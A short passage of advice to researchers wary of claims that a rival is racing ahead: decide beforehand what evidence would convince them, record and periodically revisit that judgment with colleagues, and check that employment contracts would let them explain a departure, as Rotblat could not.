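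Sceptics should also decide in advance what would convince them that a rival really is racing.

It also helps to write down and date the answer, and to agree with a few colleagues to reread it together every few months. Before signing a contract, a researcher can check whether it would let them explain their reasons if they left, which Rotblat could not do.
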